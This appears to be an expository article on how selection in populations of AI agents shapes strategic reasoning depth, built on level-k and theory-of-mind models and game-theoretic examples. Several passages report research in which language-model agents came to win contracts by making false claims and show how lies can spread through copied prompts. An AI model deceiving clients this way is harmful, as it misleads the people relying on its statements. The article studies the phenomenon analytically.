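# Selection pressures on strategic reasoning depth in populations of AI agents

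## What reasoning depth is and how a population selects for it

Reasoning depth is the number of nested steps in an agent's model of other agents. A buyer who assumes that a seller will ask the listed price has taken one step. A buyer who also considers what the seller expects her to offer has taken two. Economists have studied such reasoning in people since the 1990s. It now also matters for AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that bid, bargain and trade for their owners. Owners copy the agents that do well and drop the ones that do badly. If agents do better by thinking one step further than their rivals, this copying should make reasoning in the population deeper over time. It should also make the agents better at deception, because an agent that can track what a rival believes is in a good position to mislead that rival.

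Either half of that argument can fail. The further step of reasoning may bring no benefit, or too little to justify the extra reasoning, and false claims can spread through a population whose members don't model other agents. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms from game theory and evolutionary biology.

### Nested reasoning in a guessing game

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. The level-k model, which the economists Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the mid-1990s, uses best responses to define reasoning depth. A level-0 player acts without modelling the other players, and a player at any higher level best-responds to players one level below.

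In one game, many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and a player earns more the closer her number is to two-thirds of the group's average. Level-0 players pick at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The guesses approach 0 as the level rises. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of actions in which each player's action is a best response to everyone else's. No player gains by moving away from 0 when everyone else guesses it, while at any higher common guess each player would gain by going lower.

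A level-3 player holds the odd belief that everyone else is at exactly level 2. The cognitive hierarchy model, a variant from 2004, relaxes this assumption. As Mohlin (2009) describes it in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, a player of type *k* believes that all others belong to types 0 to *k* − 1, knows the true proportions among those lower types, and best-responds to the mixture. Suppose that 20% of players are type 0, 40% type 1, 30% type 2 and 10% type 3. A type 2 player considers only the first two groups, in the ratio one to two, and so expects an average of 38.9 and guesses 25.9.

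| Level or type | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.0 |

The same population shows why depth is no guarantee of success. If everyone plays by level-k, the average guess is 31.5 and the target 21.0. Level 2 misses by 1.2 and level 3 by 6.2, because level 3 has out-thought opponents who are mostly not there. Under the cognitive hierarchy the target is 22.3 and type 3 comes closest. What helps a player is a correct picture of the others, and an extra step supplies that only when the others really are one step behind. (In experiments most people reason at about level 1 or 2.)

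Both models describe a single encounter between strangers. For repeated play, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, defined k-ToM agents, where ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. A 0-ToM agent learns from experience how likely each of its opponent's choices is, without considering the reasons for them. A 1-ToM agent assumes that it faces a 0-ToM learner and works out what that learner must have concluded from the moves so far. From order 2 upwards, the agent must also infer from behaviour which lower order it is facing. In the guessing game, if the average has been 30 in every past round, a 0-ToM player expects 30 again and guesses 20. A 1-ToM player expects the crowd to guess 20 and so guesses 13.3. A 2-ToM player who thinks the crowd is half 0-ToM and half 1-ToM expects an average of 16.7 and guesses 11.1. Each order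 in k-ToM therefore defines a way of learning, whereas each level in level-k directly determines an action. As in the older models, a k-ToM agent always assumes that its opponent is less sophisticated than itself, so it can never recognise an opponent of its own order.

One of the games Devaine and colleagues had their agents play was hide-and-seek. Each player chooses one of two places, and the seeker wins a point from the hider if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In its Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal odds and earn nothing on average. Any departure from randomness is a pattern that an opponent can model and exploit.

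### What depth leaves out

Reasoning depth tends to go with general ability but is distinct from it. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed 394 students who chose strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level 2 than level 1. This is a correlation across people, and either trait can occur without the other. A player may model her opponent in detail but miscalculate her best response, and Mohlin mentions an argument that ordinary experiments underestimate depth for this reason. An AI agent may write excellent software while treating other agents as fixed parts of its environment.

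The Prisoner's Dilemma data also show that actions are a poor guide to depth. One student defects in every round because she believes that others choose at random, which makes her level 1. Another defects in every round because she expects the others to do so, which makes her level 2. Gill and Rosokha could tell them apart only because the experiment had asked for beliefs as well as choices. A market pays players for their actions, whatever their beliefs, so it pays both the same.

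The amount of computation doesn't measure depth either. Earlier experiments cited by Gill and Rosokha found that higher-level players think for longer, but a player can also think for a long time about something other than an opponent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Agents that wrote more tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write, got more sums right, with a correlation of 0.82. The extra work added no depth because there was no opponent to think about.

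An agent that knows what another falsely believes can exploit the error or correct it. Its willingness to deceive is a matter of disposition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish between the dispositions and the capabilities that selection can favour. They note that the two may interact; for example, an agent might turn deceptive only once it can deceive reliably.

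### From payoffs to population shares

A type is an agent's inherited or copied way of reasoning, and its fitness is the payoff that determines how fast it spreads. Evolutionary models usually use fixed strategies as types, but the models of Mohlin and of Devaine and colleagues use levels of reasoning. In Mohlin's model, agents cannot change level to suit the game, so a level's fitness is its average payoff over all the games the population plays, weighted by how often each game comes up. A level that does well in rare games but badly in common ones will therefore decline.

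The standard rule for how shares change is the replicator dynamics. Over one generation,

$$\Delta x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type *i*, $f_i$ its payoff, and $\bar f$ the average payoff of the whole population. Types that earn more than average grow, and the rest shrink.

Suppose that deep reasoners make up 20% of a population and shallow ones 80%, and that members meet at random in a zero-sum game. A deep agent wins 0.4 on average from a shallow one, and two agents of the same type break even. A deep agent meets a shallow one 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A shallow agent earns 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The population average is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × (−0.08) = 0, as it must be in a zero-sum game. The deep share therefore grows by 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064, from 20% to 26.4%. In later generations, deep agents earn less because they meet fewer shallow ones,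 but shallow agents still earn less than deep ones and eventually die out. Everyone then breaks even, as they did when the whole population was shallow, so the spread of deep reasoning has left no one better off.

A strategy or mixture is evolutionarily stable when rare newcomers cannot displace it. If $u(S,T)$ is the payoff of *S* against *T*, a resident strategy *S* is stable when every possible newcomer *T* earns less against *S* than *S* earns against itself ($u(S,S) > u(T,S)$). If those two payoffs are equal, *S* can still be stable by earning more against *T* than *T* earns against itself ($u(S,T) > u(T,T)$). In the example, the shallow type is not stable, but the deep type is, since a shallow newcomer would earn −0.4 against deep residents, who earn 0 against each other.

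Whether a level of reasoning counts as stable depends on which rivals the modeller includes. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies the replicator dynamics to three ways of working: without AI, with AI as a complement to one's own effort, and with AI as a substitute for it. The complement strategy spreads easily among people who use no AI, and looks stable until the substitute strategy enters and displaces it. Similarly, a level of reasoning that resists every rival in a model may still be displaced by one the modeller left out.

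### What gets passed on when an AI agent succeeds

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation, which means that some variants leave more copies than others. For AI agents, differential propagation can happen through three selection channels: users choose among agents, developers copy or retrain them, and agents revise their own instructions. The channels pass on different things, and none works quite like biological inheritance.

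*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who compare experiences in pairs, after which the less successful tend to imitate the more successful. A user can tell another which model she runs, what general attitude she has asked it to take, and how satisfied she is. She usually can't pass on her assistant's strategy because she doesn't know it. So users spread a choice of weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and a line or two of prompt, and the model has to work out a strategy afresh each time. A user can replace both the model and the prompt at any time, on a stranger's recommendation, whereas an animal gets its genes once, from its parents.

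Developers can copy more exactly. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated this with twenty agents that ran the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent reads before each task. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by one with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for tokens and did not penalise errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, as prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered anything. In a control group without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but the rewording itself may have favoured accuracy, which could account for part of the rise in the first market. Accuracy in the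 second market fell even though it rose in the control group.

That second market charged only for tokens, but accuracy fell along with token use because the two traits are linked inside the model. If modelling other agents, which strategic depth depends on, also takes tokens, a market that charges for tokens could remove it in the same way, even if no one selected against it.

Developers can also retrain a model on what its predecessors did well, which changes the weights. Hammond and colleagues compare training by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error, to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection. Retraining blurs this distinction because each generation can inherit what the previous one learned in use, whereas organisms mostly don't inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

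The third channel needs no population. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts from a language-model client that could see only their public statements. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, passing a strategy in words to its later self. With deception allowed, one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, raised its win rate from 12% to 56% this way while making more false claims. The result shows that false claims can help agents win and that agents will adopt them. It does not establish that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, as the paper describes it, because each agent revised its instructions only once and nobody tested whether rare honest bidders could displace a population of liars.

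Directed revision of this kind is fast. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three idealised mechanisms of adaptation after a change of environment. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the best type may take arbitrarily long to spread if it starts out very rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learn, which removes this delay. Under agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, each mechanism adapts faster than the one before. A type that reasons more deeply therefore need not exist at the start, since an agent may write deeper reasoning into its own instructions. But Lo and Zhao also prove that if the test measures the wrong thing, more search only produces the wrong behaviour sooner, and an agent that grades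 its drafts by contracts won, for example, has no reason to keep the honest ones.

Researchers disagree about how much control people keep over this selection. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, compare present-day AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people plan the selection, and worry only about systems that reproduce without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even a careful breeder can judge a complex system only by its visible behaviour. This is hard to dispute for reasoning depth, because the breeder sees only the bids and the sales, and the same bid can come from one nested step or three.

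### Lies with and without a model of the listener

Deception is behaviour that causes a false belief in another agent to the deceiver's benefit, whether or not the deceiver planned it. *AI Deception* (2025) adopts a similar functional definition, borrowed in part from the study of animal signals, in which a signal leads a receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the signaller. Other definitions require intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) quotes one by Ward and colleagues, in which the deceiver must intentionally influence the target's decision. The same paper adapts this definition to algorithms by considering only how the parties act. The target must act as though a false proposition were true, and the algorithm that caused this must not act that way itself.

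The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. Manipulation doesn't require false statements, since a well-timed appeal to urgency can be enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a type of manipulation, but only because it defines both as deliberate. Under the functional definition, the two only overlap, because a false claim can deceive even if nobody planned it.

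A supplier's agent might bid for a job that the client wants done in two weeks when the supplier needs four. To plan a lie, the agent must predict that the client will believe a promise of two weeks and award the contract because of it. It must also judge what the client can check. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) lists that judgement, along with keeping a false story consistent, among the skills that set deception apart from persuasion. A planned lie takes at least one step of depth, because the agent must model the client's beliefs. It takes two if the client expects suppliers to exaggerate and discounts their promises, because the agent must then reason about what the client thinks the supplier will say.

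Deception can also spread without planning. Suppose that suppliers' prompts spread by copying with random rewording, and one variant happens to include the false claim "we always deliver in two weeks". It starts with 10% of the population and wins 60% of its bids, while truthful variants win 40%. The average win rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42, so the false variant's share grows by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.42) = 0.018 in the first generation, to 11.8%. If the win rates hold, it has a majority by the twelfth generation. Clients are deceived in the functional sense throughout, although no supplier ever represents what a client believes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives an extreme biological example: the rabies virus evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts without any intelligence.

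A language model can also produce the false sentence simply because training made those words likely. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts such a model with a policy that favours the falsehood for its expected misleading effect. The output can be identical, but the two should react differently when the listener changes. If the client can check delivery times, a planner that knows this will drop the promise at once, while a copied promise will stay in the prompt until selection removes it after enough lost contracts. Counting lies cannot reveal this difference. Ying and colleagues define deception as intentional misleading, but they count statements that contradict an agent's private profile, which are false whatever produced them.

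In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention, but doubts that it has done so in today's models. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones and pass on the trait over many generations, whereas Boudry says AI companies retrain their models whenever they catch them deceiving. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether evolution or training produced it. Boudry's conditions are still the right ones to look for, but the supplier example meets them only because its clients never learn. Once clients begin to doubt the two-week promise, an agent that always makes it loses its advantage, and one that can work out which claims they still believe can gain from its reasoning depth.

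## Which one-off games reward a further step of reasoning

Modelling other agents helps only if it improves on what an agent could learn from experience alone. An agent that meets the same situation every day can find a good response by trial and error, without asking why the others act as they do. A first step of reasoning therefore helps when situations keep changing. Whether a second or third step helps depends on the game, and in some games a newcomer to a population of deep reasoners does better by reasoning less than they do.

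### Changing games and the first step

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models a population whose games keep changing. In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. Each game draws its four outcomes at random from a pool that gains a new outcome every period. Players know what each outcome is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to players in the other role.

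Suppose the first player can go left, which lets the second player choose between the first player's best and worst outcomes, or right, which lets the second player choose between two middling ones. Left is correct only if the second player would pick the first player's best outcome. When the two players' payoffs are independent, that happens half the time. A first player who ignores the second player's preferences therefore gets half of these games wrong, whatever rule she follows.

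Naive players in this model start from scratch in each new game, although they may play familiar games arbitrarily well. Sophisticated players assume that others choose what they prefer. Because all second players share the same preferences, sophisticated players learn a ranking from each choice between two outcomes and can use it in every later game that contains both.

They have this advantage because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. A pool of 100 outcomes contains 4,950 pairs but allows 100 million games. In the model, the population plays about $n^{\alpha}$ games while the pool holds *n* outcomes, so a low α means that new outcomes arrive quickly relative to play. If α is 2 and the pool starts with one outcome, players will have seen about 338,000 games by the time the pool grows past 100 outcomes. That is 68 games per pair, but at most 0.3% of the possible games.

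Robalino and Robson prove that when α lies between 1 and 3, players who learn others' preferences and respond optimally to them eventually take over the population, even if their reasoning slightly reduces their fitness. (With *A* actions at each move, the upper limit is $A^2 - 1$.) Below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up. Above 3, naive players have met nearly every game before and may do just as well. A noisier version of the result should hold even if each new outcome replaced an old one, keeping the pool the same size, because naive players would still keep facing games they had never seen.

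The theorem supports the claim that selection favors attributing preferences to others, but it is weaker evidence that selection favors deeper reasoning. In a game with three movers, the first must know what the middle player knows about the last. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012), an earlier version of the work, points out that players in the model get this knowledge without an extra step of reasoning. Everyone sees every choice, so once the last player has revealed a preference, all the sophisticated players know it and know that the others know it. Agents that bargain in private would have to work out what the others know.

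Players in the model also gain nothing by disguising their preferences, because they meet at random in a large population and observe only the overall behavior of the players in each role. But Robalino and Robson use a deceptive act to illustrate their two kinds of player. Vervet monkeys on the losing side of a fight sometimes give the alarm call for a leopard, and both groups scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident while losing and repeated what worked. As with planned and copied lies, the two can be told apart only when circumstances change. A monkey that understands the fear could exploit it at the first attempt in a new kind of conflict, while one that had only learned the habit would need another accident.

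People seem to learn in the sophisticated way, at least in part. In laboratory experiments by Robalino, Robson and Erik Kimbrough, participants learned their opponents' preferences over time but didn't learn complete games.

In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul kept each pair of opponents together for 100 rounds and drew new payoffs every round. One of their seven agents played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Three others chose the action with the highest expected value, assuming that the opponent picks at random. The last three assumed that the opponent reasons as these three do, and inferred from its moves how much it cares about other players' payoffs. Each group of three had a selfish, an altruistic and a spiteful member. In level-k terms, the first group is at level 1 and the second at level 2, although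 Qi and Vul number them one lower.

Qi and Vul then let each type of agent's share of the population grow with its average payoff. When every round was some version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat took over. When the rounds covered all kinds of symmetric two-action games, tit-for-tat collapsed and the population settled at about 70% selfish level-1 agents and 30% selfish level-2 agents. When they dropped the symmetry requirement, tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random, and the selfish level-2 agent won. A follow-up, *The Evolution of Theory of Mind on Welfare Tradeoff Ratios* (2022), reports that none of the environments usually studied in game theory gives an advantage to agents that infer how much others care about them.

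These simulations all began with equal shares, and none included a level-3 agent, so the winner in the widest set of games was the deepest agent available. The 70/30 split is more informative, because something about symmetric games stopped the deeper agents from taking over even though the games kept changing.

### Games in which levels coexist

In Mohlin's model, levels of reasoning become more or less common depending on their payoffs. Agents meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game and can't see each other's level. The 2009 version uses the cognitive hierarchy, and the published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses level-k. All but one of the 2009 results on types hold under both, and level-k makes examples simpler because each level always takes the same action in a given game.

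In some games, reasoning beyond level 1 brings no advantage. Suppose two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go after it, and a hunter who tries alone gets 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 3, so level 1 hunts hare. Hare is also the best response to a hare hunter, so every higher level hunts hare too. Level 0 earns less and dies out, and the other levels keep whatever proportions they started with. Mohlin proves this for every coordination game, meaning a game in which each action is the best response to itself. Even a population at level 50 still catches hares worth 3 when it could have stags worth 4. Higher levels have no advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because defection is the best response to any action and so every level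 above 0 defects.

Hawk-Dove is different. Two animals contest a prize worth 2, and each can fight for it (Hawk) or give way if attacked (Dove). Two Doves share the prize and get 1 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. When two Hawks fight, the winner gets 2 and the loser is injured and gets −6, so each gets (2 − 6)/2 = −2 on average.

Level 0 plays each action half the time. Against it, Hawk earns 0 on average and Dove earns 0.5, so level 1 plays Dove. Level 2 expects a Dove and plays Hawk. Level 3 expects a Hawk and goes back to Dove, and the actions alternate from there. If a population contains only levels 1 and 2, and *p* is the share at level 2, the average payoffs are

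$$\text{Dove: } 1-p, \qquad \text{Hawk: } 2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p.$$

Both levels earn 2/3 when *p* is one third, and selection moves the population back toward this mixture. When only 10% are at level 2, Hawks earn 1.6 and Doves 0.9, so level 2 grows. When half are at level 2, Hawks earn 0 and Doves 0.5, so level 2 shrinks. Before level 2 appeared, everyone was a Dove and earned 1, so the move to this mixture lowers everyone's payoff by a third.

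Adding level 3 does not change this outcome. Level-3 players choose Dove, so levels 1 and 3 together make up two thirds of the population, in any proportion. A level-4 group would share the remaining third with level 2. Mohlin proves the general result for two-action games whose only evolutionarily stable strategy is a mixture of both actions. The population's overall play converges to that mixture from any starting point that includes all levels, and no single-level population is stable.

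In such games, an agent does better by acting differently from the majority. In a population entirely at level 1, a level-2 newcomer earns 2 per meeting while the residents earn 1. A level-4 newcomer also earns 2, as does one that always plays Hawk without modelling anyone. In a population entirely at level 2, everyone fights and earns −2, and a newcomer does better by reasoning one step less. Which action each level plays also depends on how level 0 is assumed to play. Modellers usually have level 0 choose at random with equal odds, as Gill and Rosokha do for strategies in repeated games. If level 0 instead played Hawk less than a third of the time, level 1 would play Hawk and level 2 Dove, and level 2 would hold the two-thirds share.

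The same structure accounts for Qi and Vul's 70/30 split. Take any symmetric two-action game in which levels 1 and 2 act differently, and let level 1 choose *a* and level 2 choose *b*. Level 1 prefers *a* because it does at least as well on average against a random opponent, so $u(a,a) + u(a,b) \ge u(b,a) + u(b,b)$. Rearranged, this becomes

$$u(a,b) - u(b,b) \;\ge\; u(b,a) - u(a,a).$$

The right-hand side is level 2's gain over level 1 against a level-1 opponent, and the left-hand side is its loss relative to level 1 against a level-2 opponent. In the Hawk-Dove example, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2. Because the loss is never smaller than the gain, level 2 can't make up more than half of a stable mixture of the two levels. The selfish level-2 agents made up 30%. The inequality doesn't apply to asymmetric games, where the selfish level-2 agents took over.

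### Games in which each step undercuts the last

To find a game that rewards deeper reasoning at every step, Mohlin turned to the idea that primates became intelligent by competing to outwit each other. In a much-cited example, a chimpanzee named Belle knew where experimenters had hidden food and tried to keep it from Rock, a dominant male. Rock took whatever she uncovered, so she began sitting on the food until he left. He learned to push her aside and search where she sat. She then began stopping short of the hiding place, and he widened his search. Eventually she waited until he looked away, and he would sometimes walk away, then turn around just as she was about to uncover the food.

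In Mohlin's "Machiavellian" games, the strategies run in order from naive to devious. The best reply to any strategy is a slightly more devious one, and going further than that lowers the payoff, except that the most devious strategy is the best reply to itself. The chimpanzees' contest fits this pattern, and several of its moves are deceptive. This doesn't show that either animal was reasoning about the other's beliefs, because both had many trials in which to learn what worked, and Mohlin's model assumes such reasoning and provides no test for it.

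The Traveler's Dilemma is a Machiavellian game. Two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost luggage. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with a bonus added for the traveller who made it and a penalty of the same size for the other. If claims are whole numbers from 0 to 6 and the bonus is 1.2, the best response to a random claim is 4, so level 1 claims 4. Undercutting the other traveller by 1 earns the 1.2 bonus and lowers the compensation by only 1, so each further level claims 1 less than the level before it, down to level 5, which claims 0.

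| Payoff to | against level 1 | against level 2 | against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (claims 4) | 4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Level 2 (claims 3) | 4.2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Level 3 (claims 2) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2 |

A level-2 newcomer among level-1 residents earns 4.2 to their 4 and spreads. Once level 2 is common, level 3 earns 3.2 to its 3 and spreads in turn. Mohlin proves that in every game of this class, when no one can see how an opponent reasons, only the levels deep enough to reach the Nash equilibrium survive, provided that the population contains such levels at the start. Here that means level 5 and above. Selection stops there, because level 6 also claims 0 and earns no more than level 5. With claims from 2 to 200 and a bonus of 2, values that Mohlin also uses, level 1 claims 196 and the race would continue to about level 195. (The outcome can change when deeper agents recognise shallower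 ones.)

Reasoning depth has to increase gradually in this game. A level-3 newcomer among level-1 residents earns 3.2 while they earn 4, because it undercuts level-2 rivals who aren't there. It can spread only after level 2 has spread. A cognitive-hierarchy player of type 3 knows the true proportions of the lower types, so it would claim 3 and avoid this mistake. The race also leaves everyone worse off, with average earnings falling from 4 at level 1 to 3 at level 2 and 0 at level 5.

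An agent that does no strategic reasoning can displace deeper reasoners once the population has reached level 4. Mohlin adds a type that always plays the Nash equilibrium, which here means claiming 0 whatever the population looks like. This type earns 1.2 among either level-3 or level-4 residents. That is too little to invade the level-3 residents, who earn 2 each, but enough to take over from the level-4 residents, who earn 1 each.

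A mix of games gives intermediate results. Suppose agents at levels 1 and 2 sometimes play this Traveler's Dilemma and sometimes play the Hawk-Dove game above. If a quarter of their meetings are Traveler's Dilemmas, level 2 settles at 40% of the population. If half are, it settles at 60%, and if more than 62.5% are, it takes over completely. These figures depend on the stakes. With the Hawk-Dove payoffs doubled, level 2 would take over only if more than about 77% of the meetings were Traveler's Dilemmas.

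Mohlin also considered a type that knows exactly how the rest of the population plays and best-responds to it. Once that type is present, the population's overall play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, provided that nobody can see an opponent's type. In Hawk-Dove this type can make up the whole population, which no ordinary level can do. Mohlin doubts that natural selection would produce it, because evolution works in small steps and the intermediate ones may not be advantageous enough to spread. That obstacle seems smaller for AI agents. A developer with records of how rival agents have played could give an agent a nearly correct picture of their play without making it reason through more levels.

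### Being right and being smart

The success of a fixed rule has a precedent in Stahl's *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, a 1991 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1993. It asked whether evolution would justify game theory's usual assumption that players are extremely intelligent. In Stahl's model, each "dumb" player always uses one strategy. A smart-1 player knows how many dumb players there are and what they do, and rejects any strategy that couldn't be a best response given those facts. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players do, and so on. If several strategies remain, the player chooses between them using an inherited ranking.

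If repeated elimination of bad strategies leaves only one, as in the Traveler's Dilemma, dumb players who happen to use that strategy earn as much as the smartest players and never die out. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". More generally, whenever the population's play settles down, no level of smartness drives out the others, and as long as smartness has an upper limit, dumb players never disappear.

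Stennek (2000), in *The Survival Value of Assuming Others to be Rational*, found that the value of reasoning about others depends on what an agent does after ruling out an action. Suppose an agent picks each of three actions a third of the time, then realises that the second is better than the first whatever anyone else does. Stennek's "attraction principle" requires the agent to move the first action's whole share to the second, which it then picks two thirds of the time. This change can only help. Splitting the share between the second and third actions would break the principle, and could hurt the agent because the third may be worse than the first. Stennek proves that rationality, and knowledge of others' rationality, survive if and only if the agent's procedure follows this principle.

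Mohlin has three objections to this earlier work. It has the population play one fixed game repeatedly, with some players tied to fixed strategies, so it can't explain how people behave in unfamiliar games. Its models of behaviour lack the experimental support that level-k and the cognitive hierarchy have. And because inherited rankings settle many of the choices, it mixes up the evolution of reasoning about others with the evolution of good decision-making. The last objection is the strongest, since a smart player in Stahl's model can do badly merely by inheriting a poor ranking. The first applies partly to Mohlin's own work, which proves results for one game at a time and infers from them what would happen in a mixture of games. But unlike a fixed strategy, Mohlin's levels specify what an agent does in a game it has never seen.

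Stahl anticipated the complaint about a single game and replied that dumb players could inherit a list with one action for each game. With two actions and ten games there are 1,024 possible lists, and a player born with the correct one would again match the smartest reasoner. This reply fails when the pool of outcomes keeps growing, as in Robalino and Robson's model, because any rule fixed in advance goes wrong in some share of the new games. In hindsight, some rule will have been right every time, but nobody could have picked it beforehand. Stahl also argued that if dumb players did die out, smart-1 players would take their place as the shallowest type that does as well as any other. Robalino and Robson's result is compatible with that, since their players gain from learning what others want but get no separate reward for deeper nesting.

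A supplier's agent whose prompt tells it always to promise delivery in two weeks is close to one of Stahl's "dumb" players. As long as clients believe the promise, the agent can win as many contracts as one that has worked out why the lie succeeds.

### How deep people reason

Mohlin set out to explain why human reasoning is both shallow and varied. In most experiments, very few people reason above level 2, although in one that Mohlin cites, the largest group was at the fourth step. Age accounts for only part of the variation. Marginal Revolution's *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021) describes a study in which some very young players always chose the equilibrium, while some young adults couldn't manage two rounds of ruling out bad options. Georganas, Healy and Weber note that level-k models have matched the overall distribution of choices in several one-shot experiments.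 But Mohlin's model requires each person to have a fixed level, which a good fit to the group's choices doesn't establish.

A strength of the model is that shallow reasoners can persist alongside deeper ones even with no penalty for deeper reasoning. Mohlin left out such a penalty because any formula for it would have been arbitrary, and adding one would only help the shallower levels. But the model explains why levels vary better than why they are low. In Hawk-Dove, a population split between levels 50 and 51 is as stable as one split between levels 1 and 2, as long as a third of its members play Hawk, so something else must keep the levels low.

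Simulations that add errors come closer to the human pattern. In one simulation from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), players with partly conflicting interests met only once and had no chance to learn. Level 2 could dominate while higher levels quickly disappeared, and some level-0 players survived. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) also found populations concentrated at levels 1 to 3. Deeper reasoning carried no separate penalty, but each further step compounded the errors in the steps before it.

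## Repeated games against opponents who learn

An agent that plays the same opponent many times can learn how that opponent reasons by observing its moves. The opponent is learning too, so each side is trying to predict behaviour that changes in response to its own. In some of these games the deepest reasoners take over the population, while in others agents gain nothing by reasoning beyond two steps and do best when their partners reason to a different depth.

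### How a k-ToM agent updates its beliefs

Suppose the seeker in hide-and-seek is a 0-ToM agent. It assumes that the hider goes left with some probability, which may drift over time. In the model of Devaine and colleagues, the seeker keeps an estimate $\mu$ of this probability, written as log-odds (0 means even odds, and a positive number means that left is more likely), and a measure $\Sigma$ of its own uncertainty. After each round it updates both:

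$$\Sigma_t = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\Sigma_{t-1}+\sigma} + s(\mu_{t-1})\,\bigl(1-s(\mu_{t-1})\bigr)}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \Sigma_t\,\bigl(a_t - s(\mu_{t-1})\bigr).$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the hider went left and 0 otherwise, and $s(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The volatility $\sigma$ is how quickly the seeker expects the hider's habits to change. The term $a_t - s(\mu_{t-1})$ is the prediction error. The estimate moves further after a bigger error, and further still if the seeker is uncertain. If the seeker starts at even odds with an uncertainty of 1 and a volatility of 0, and the hider goes left twice, the estimated probability of left rises from 50% to 60% and then to 66%. (The full model shades its predictions slightly back toward 50% to allow for the remaining uncertainty.)

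The seeker then usually picks the option with the higher expected payoff. It searches left with probability $s((V_L - V_R)/\beta)$, where $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the expected payoffs of left and right, and $\beta$ sets how random its choices are. With an estimate of 66%, the expected payoffs are 0.32 for left and −0.32 for right, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the seeker searches left 78% of the time.

A 1-ToM hider anticipates this. It remembers going left twice, works out what a 0-ToM seeker would have learned from that, and goes right. But it doesn't know the seeker's volatility or randomness, so it has to infer them from the seeker's reactions. If the seeker keeps searching left long after the hider has switched, the hider concludes that the seeker's volatility is low.

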